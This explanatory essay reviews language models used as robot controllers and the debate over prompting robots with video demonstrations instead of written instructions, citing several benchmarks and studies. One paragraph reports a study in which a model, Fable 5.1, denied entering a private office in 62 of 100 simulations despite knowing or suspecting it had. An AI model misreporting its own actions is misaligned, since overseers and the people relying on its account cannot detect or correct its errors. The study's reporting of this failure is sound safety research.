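In *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay dated 7 September 2026, MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola describes a language model using a robot as a tool, as it already uses a calculator, a web search or a whole computer. Researchers had confined language models to high-level planning because they answered too slowly for a moving world, had poor spatial intelligence, and didn't understand cause and effect well enough in physical settings. Isola thinks newer models, namely Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, are beginning to overcome these three limits.

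Most of the essay is about what would follow. Developers currently fit robot intelligence to each type of machine and mostly run it on the device, which makes adoption slow and deliberate. A language model runs in the cloud and is not tuned to any one body, so an owner could connect a factory arm or a car to it without new hardware, using a software update that exposes the machine's sensors and motors. Isola's claim is therefore more about how fast robot abilities spread than how good any single robot becomes.

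In the essay, Isola concedes that robots under language-model control are "still far less performant than dedicated solutions", that slow reasoning and internet connections both add delay, and that established systems may be more reliable where safety is at stake. Connecting robots to the internet also exposes them to hackers. Isola suspects that the technical limits are surmountable but does not measure how quickly they are shrinking, and the essay's evidence is mainly recent demonstrations.

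One of those came from Anthropic, which tested its Claude models at several levels of control. At the lowest level, the models set the force of each motor. At higher levels, they wrote control code, trained a controller by trial and error, or gave high-level directions to a pretrained robot policy. The tasks included balancing a pendulum, making legged robots walk, and grasping objects with an arm. Anthropic reports that models are getting better at robotics.

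Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes another demonstration, from the week after Astra's release on 3 September. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Williams calls the painting after five iterations astonishingly good. The demonstration is an impressive test of spatial sense, though an OpenAI employee chose the task and painting gives the model time to think.

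### Trials of direct control

Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, measured success rates on a physical two-armed robot and reported the results on its blog in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026). In one setup, GPT-6 Astra controlled the arms directly from camera images. In another, Astra or a second model, Jev, chose from a set of predefined motions using text descriptions.

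| Method | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, direct control from images | Harder object selection | 90% |
| Classical control software | Harder object selection | 30% |
| Astra, choosing predefined motions | Simpler | 25% |
| Jev, choosing predefined motions | Simpler | 0% |

SayCan's list of skills kept the language model's suggestions practical, but here the list was a handicap. This is probably because a predefined motion can miss by a few centimetres and the model cannot adjust it, while a model that moves the arm itself can look again and correct the error. However, the comparison does not isolate that effect, because direct control used images and the other arrangement used text descriptions. Astra may have done better partly because it had a better view of the scene.

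Toropov's summary gives the results as percentages without the number of trials. A score of 90% could mean 90 successes in 100 trials or nine in ten, and luck could greatly affect a result from only ten trials. Toloka also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells datasets to model developers and runs a ranking of models.

Toloka had to adjust the set-up because Astra was slow to respond. If a gripper moves at 10 cm per second and the model takes three seconds to answer, the gripper travels 30 cm before any correction arrives. The robot therefore has to move in short steps and wait, or follow several planned movements without checking. That may be fine for picking a block off a table, but the robot won't catch a mug that has started to slip. Each episode also cost about $5, so a household robot that did 20 such jobs a day would cost about $100 a day to run.

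Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November, covers more systems. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, combines benchmark results into an index. Language models now rank first and second on it, ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. At least on benchmark scores, this makes Isola's concession of 11 weeks earlier out of date. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year and then to 43% in three months.

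Some of Playground's larger figures need translating. It reports that the leader's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in those three months. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a hypothetical rise from 10% to 70% multiplies them by 21:

(0.70 / 0.30) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) = 21

That would be a very large improvement, but it would not make a robot 21 times as useful. Playground also says that robots are still slow, most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, and the most capable systems cost the most. If the recent pace holds, it projects that within a year the top system will complete about 90% of the hardest tasks on a major real-robot benchmark, in minutes and for roughly $12 per task. Three months of unusually fast progress is weak evidence for that forecast.

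Grounding remains a problem even for models that can move a robot well. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, cite two 2026 studies in which Astra beat leading VLAs at manipulation. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures would happen in a home.

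The study also found that in 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A closed-loop system that relied on the model's own account of its actions would not have detected or corrected the error in those runs.

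## Paxton's case for showing robots a task instead of describing it, 2026

Nearly every system described so far takes a sentence as its instruction. In the essay of 28 August 2026, Paxton argues that a sentence is a poor way to tell a robot what to do, no matter how good its planner is. Paxton favours in-context learning, in which a robot performs a new task from an example supplied at run time, without retraining.

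### From groceries to video

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language leaves out much of a physical task. "Put away the groceries" doesn't include where the milk goes, how the labels should face, or that this household pushes all its jars against one side of the fridge.
2. Robots, like most AI systems, work best when the task is clear and the model has nothing to guess.
3. A demonstration supplies the missing details, because it shows how the robot should move at each instant.
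4. People already learn physical skills this way. Someone who wants to fix a dryer goes to YouTube, not Wikipedia.
5. People should therefore be able to prompt a robot with video.

Paxton explains the first step by saying that text consists of symbols, while the physical world has few ready-made ones. Someone has to choose them, which Paxton considers a large part of a writer's skill. A video would spare the robot's owner that work. Paxton hopes that people without robotics training could then use a robot to solve their own problems.

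There is a gap between steps 3 and 5. Paxton's ideal demonstration is "on the same hardware", which would record the robot's own movements. A video of a person's hands lacks that record, so evidence for prompting with robot demonstrations doesn't automatically support prompting with human videos.

The argument also covers only one part of planning, which is stating the task. A demonstration of a whole job shows one order of steps that worked once, but not what to do first if the fridge is already full or how to recover when a jar slips. The robot still needs a planner to handle those cases, or a policy that has learned to adapt.

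### Following an example and replaying one

Paxton cites *Behavior Prompting Policy* (2026), which Patel, Pekarek and colleagues revised in October and retitled *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026). The new version examines when a policy can follow a demonstration and how it does so. The prompt is a recording of camera images and movements. The policy finds the moment in the recording most similar to its current view and uses what happened next as a guide.

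This gives the policy a limited ability to recover. When someone erased part of a drawing midway, the policy's attention jumped back to the matching point in the demonstration and moved forward from there. That works because the demonstration contained the earlier state of the drawing. If a jar breaks while a robot is putting away groceries, a clean demonstration of the task has no matching point.

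Patel and colleagues trained and tested the policy on up to 2,000 computer-generated tasks. On new drawings, its error was 80.7% lower than that of a policy that saw only a picture of the finished drawing. On simulated two-step tabletop jobs, it beat a policy prompted with language by 10.7% when training had included examples of the second step following the first, and by 20.8% when it had not.

For a fixed number of training demonstrations, a few examples of many tasks worked better than many examples of a few tasks. Drawing error kept falling until the training set had about 1,000 tasks. The new tabletop tasks combined skills from training, and the prompts showed the same objects and scenes as the tests. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a robot could follow a demonstration filmed in someone else's kitchen.

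A laundry experiment went against Paxton's argument. Patel and colleagues trained a real two-armed robot on three ways to fold a sweater. On the bottom-up fold, the language-prompted policy succeeded in all 25 trials and the demonstration-prompted one in 15. In six of the ten failures, the robot competently folded the sweater's right arm instead. With only three possible folds, a short label is enough to identify the correct one. Patel and colleagues suspect that the demonstration's extra details, such as its length and the position of the sweater, made the fold harder to identify.

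The other study Paxton discusses uses demonstrations more literally. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a one-armed robot 1,000 tasks with a single demonstration each. This took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. Their system, MT3, works in four steps:

1. It uses a written description of the task to find stored demonstrations of the same action on the same kind of object.
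2. It picks the one whose object has the most similar shape and position.
3. It estimates how the new object is turned and moves the gripper to the matching starting position.
4. It replays the recorded movement.

In two trials per task, MT3 succeeded 78.25% of the time on the 1,000 tasks and 68% of the time on 100 further tasks with new objects. Its success rate was above 80% for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping. In a smaller comparison, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than any of the rival methods did with 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues still expect a single neural network to overtake it when data is plentiful.

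Once the replay starts, MT3 cannot detect an error or change its movement. Plugs and small keys were difficult because a few millimetres of error ruined the attempt, and fabric was difficult because it moves differently each time. The system also handles only one interaction at a time, so jobs with several steps need a separate planner. MT3 is good evidence that one example can teach a movement, but it still needs words to choose the demonstration, so it is weak evidence that examples can replace instructions.

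### Larger models and longer jobs

The results that most excited Paxton came from companies. Skild trained its S1 model on recordings in which only a demonstration specified the task. The demonstration could involve a different scene, viewpoint or body, so the model could not succeed by copying the movements exactly. In one test, the robot began potting a plant about 11 minutes after someone started recording a video of the task.

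Skild AI's *Introducing S1* compares this model with a VLA that had the same training data but received written instructions:

| Tasks | Training data | Written instruction | Video demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1,000 hours | 53% | 43% |
| New | 100,000 hours | 9% | 66% |

These are success rates per step, and a person intervened after each failure so the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If each step independently succeeded 66% of the time, a ten-step job would finish without help less than 2% of the time (0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016). Skild shows S1 completing jobs of up to ten minutes, and the model often retries after a mistake, but the 66% figure does not measure how often it finishes such a job.

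The 9% figure also covers only one kind of language prompting. Skild did not test a general-purpose language model that could reason about the instruction or learn from practice. For instance, the models in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) practise each task five times and keep the notes and code they wrote.

For a job that a robot will do every day, ordinary training may still be better. Skild estimates that one video was equivalent to about 380 training examples on a new task, but 2,000 examples raised the VLA's success rate to 86%.

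Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% average success on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Brief training on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. The model's memory holds only 30 seconds, including the demonstration, so a video of someone unpacking a week's shopping would be too long. Generalist has joined two short demonstrations, unzipping a pouch and taking out money, and the robot produced the movements in between.

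Paxton also cites Rhoda, whose base model learned from years of first-person and third-person video, and open research by RobbyAnt, the robotics team of China's Ant Group. Paxton concludes that the four results "demonstrated conclusively" that developers can scale up in-context learning for general manipulation. Skild and Generalist obtained similar abilities with different training, which makes the basic effect credible. But each company chose and scored its own tests, so "conclusively" is too strong.

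### Whether developers have to train for it

Large language models can follow examples in a prompt even though their developers did not set out to teach them to. Paxton writes that the same ability does not seem to arise naturally in robots, and that developers often have to train a model specifically to use earlier video.

Differences in the training data probably explain this. Web pages contain many lists, exercises and question-and-answer pairs in which the earlier entries help predict the next one. A typical robot recording comes with an instruction and a picture of the scene, which together usually determine the next movement, so a model trained on such recordings gains little from looking at a demonstration. Skild AI removed the instruction and used a wide range of tasks, so that the same scene could lead to many different jobs and only the demonstration showed which one to do. The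 laundry policy was trained on too few tasks to learn to use demonstrations well.

Generalist AI gives a conflicting account. It did not train GEN-1.5 to follow demonstrations and was surprised that the model could. One explanation it suggests is that physical work is repetitive and the model learned to continue the pattern. For example, a recording of someone packing 40 boxes contains 39 demonstrations of how to pack the next one. If that explanation is right, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the training data did contain unlabelled demonstrations. Generalist says the cause is hard to pinpoint, and Paxton's "often" allows for exceptions.

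### What a demonstration leaves open

A video shows what someone did but not which parts mattered. If a person puts the milk on the top shelf, perhaps milk always goes there, or perhaps the fridge door was full that day. If the door has space next week, the video doesn't show whether the milk should go there or on the shelf. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, make this objection to earlier in-context methods, since the same movements can serve different goals. They add visual reasoning to the prompt to represent what the demonstrator intended. A sentence such as "milk goes in the door if there's room" would also resolve the ambiguity.

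Video leaves out touch as well. Two people can seem to wipe a table the same way while pressing with very different force. Earlier methods focused on sight and movement, so *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) adds a record of how contact forces changed during the demonstration.

Some of S1's most impressive behaviour complicates Paxton's second step. When a demonstration used a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, S1 watered the plant with the cup. When a glass was already nearly full, S1 only topped it off. These were sensible guesses about the goal, but Paxton wanted demonstrations to reduce guessing. A robot that interprets a video this freely might also ignore the position of the jars.

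A language model that uses the robot as a tool, as Isola proposes, could ask about the jars and save the answer. It could also apply a rule, such as throwing away food past its date, to situations that no video showed. Nobody appears to have published these arguments as a direct reply to Paxton, but the developers of the systems Paxton cites accept part of the point. Skild says "Hand me the mug" needs no demonstration, Generalist agrees that language is enough for some tasks, and Patel and colleagues want future policies to choose between words, pictures and demonstrations. Most of Stretch AI's spoken commands were about as simple as Skild's example. Showing a robot how to put away the groceries also means putting them away yourself, so the demonstration saves work only if the job comes up again.

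Several groups now combine words with images. The newsletter Understanding AI describes π0.7, a model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. For each step, the model generates a short description and pictures of what the robot's cameras should see when the step is complete. The pictures help with movements that are hard to describe. The company's recent models also keep a written record of what they have done, which helps when a picture doesn't show, for example, whether the salt is already in a mixing bowl. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives a robot both a video of a person's actions and a written instruction. This combination fits the groceries example better than video alone, because a person can use the video to show how to arrange the jars and the instruction to say whether the arrangement matters.

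### Why it is hard to tell what works

In *Robotics Evaluation Is Changing Fast*, an essay of 4 December 2026, Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who told a workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck" because a good signal takes a very long time to get once models are doing fairly well. Paxton adds in the subtitle that better models are making new types of evaluation possible.

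Good models take longer to compare. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two robots, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They need about 40 trials per robot if the true success rates are 30% and 60%, but about 430 if the rates are 90% and 95%. At five minutes per trial, including putting everything back, the first comparison takes under seven hours and the second takes about three days of continuous work.

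Simulation avoids the tidying up, but in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* Paxton points out that someone then has to set the weight and friction of each object and define success for each task. Developers can also choose from many simulated benchmarks the ones on which their model does best. Paxton says that on real robots, hardware such as motors and sensor placement often matters more than the algorithm.

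These problems make the in-context results hard to rank. Generalist's 59%, Skild's 66% and MT3's 68% on new objects come from different robots and different tests. Generalist measured short tasks, Skild counted steps while a person repaired failures, and MT3 had a written description and a stored demonstration of a similar task. Paxton suggests one remedy in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, which calls the HomeRobot competition a "middling success". Paxton would now choose a robot costing less than a tenth as much as Stretch, so that every team could buy one and run the same test in its own lab under written rules.

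Results also go out of date quickly. In November, nine of the ten highest-ranked policies in Playground's index were under about three months old, including the two language models at the top. Skild's August comparison included neither of those two models. A more current test of Paxton's argument would compare how well one of them performs the same tasks on the same robot when given a written instruction, a demonstration, or both.
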